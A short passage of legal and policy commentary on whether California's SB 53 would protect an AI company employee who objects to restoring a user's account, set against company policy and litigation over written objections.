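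Suppose a colleague objected to restoring the account today, with SB 53 in force. If she feared that the man was getting expert help with a weapon that could kill hundreds of people, the Act might protect her, provided handling such risks was part of her job. If she was worried about the woman he was stalking, the Act almost certainly would not protect her, because harm to one person does not meet California's definition of a catastrophe. OpenAI's own policy would cover both objections, but an employee may find a company policy much harder to enforce in court than a statute.

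In either case, the plaintiff could use her written objection to show that the company knew of the danger. The Tumbler Ridge families are relying on such a recommendation. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer that staff raise doubts by telephone, which would leave a reviewer who had been right with no written record of her objection.
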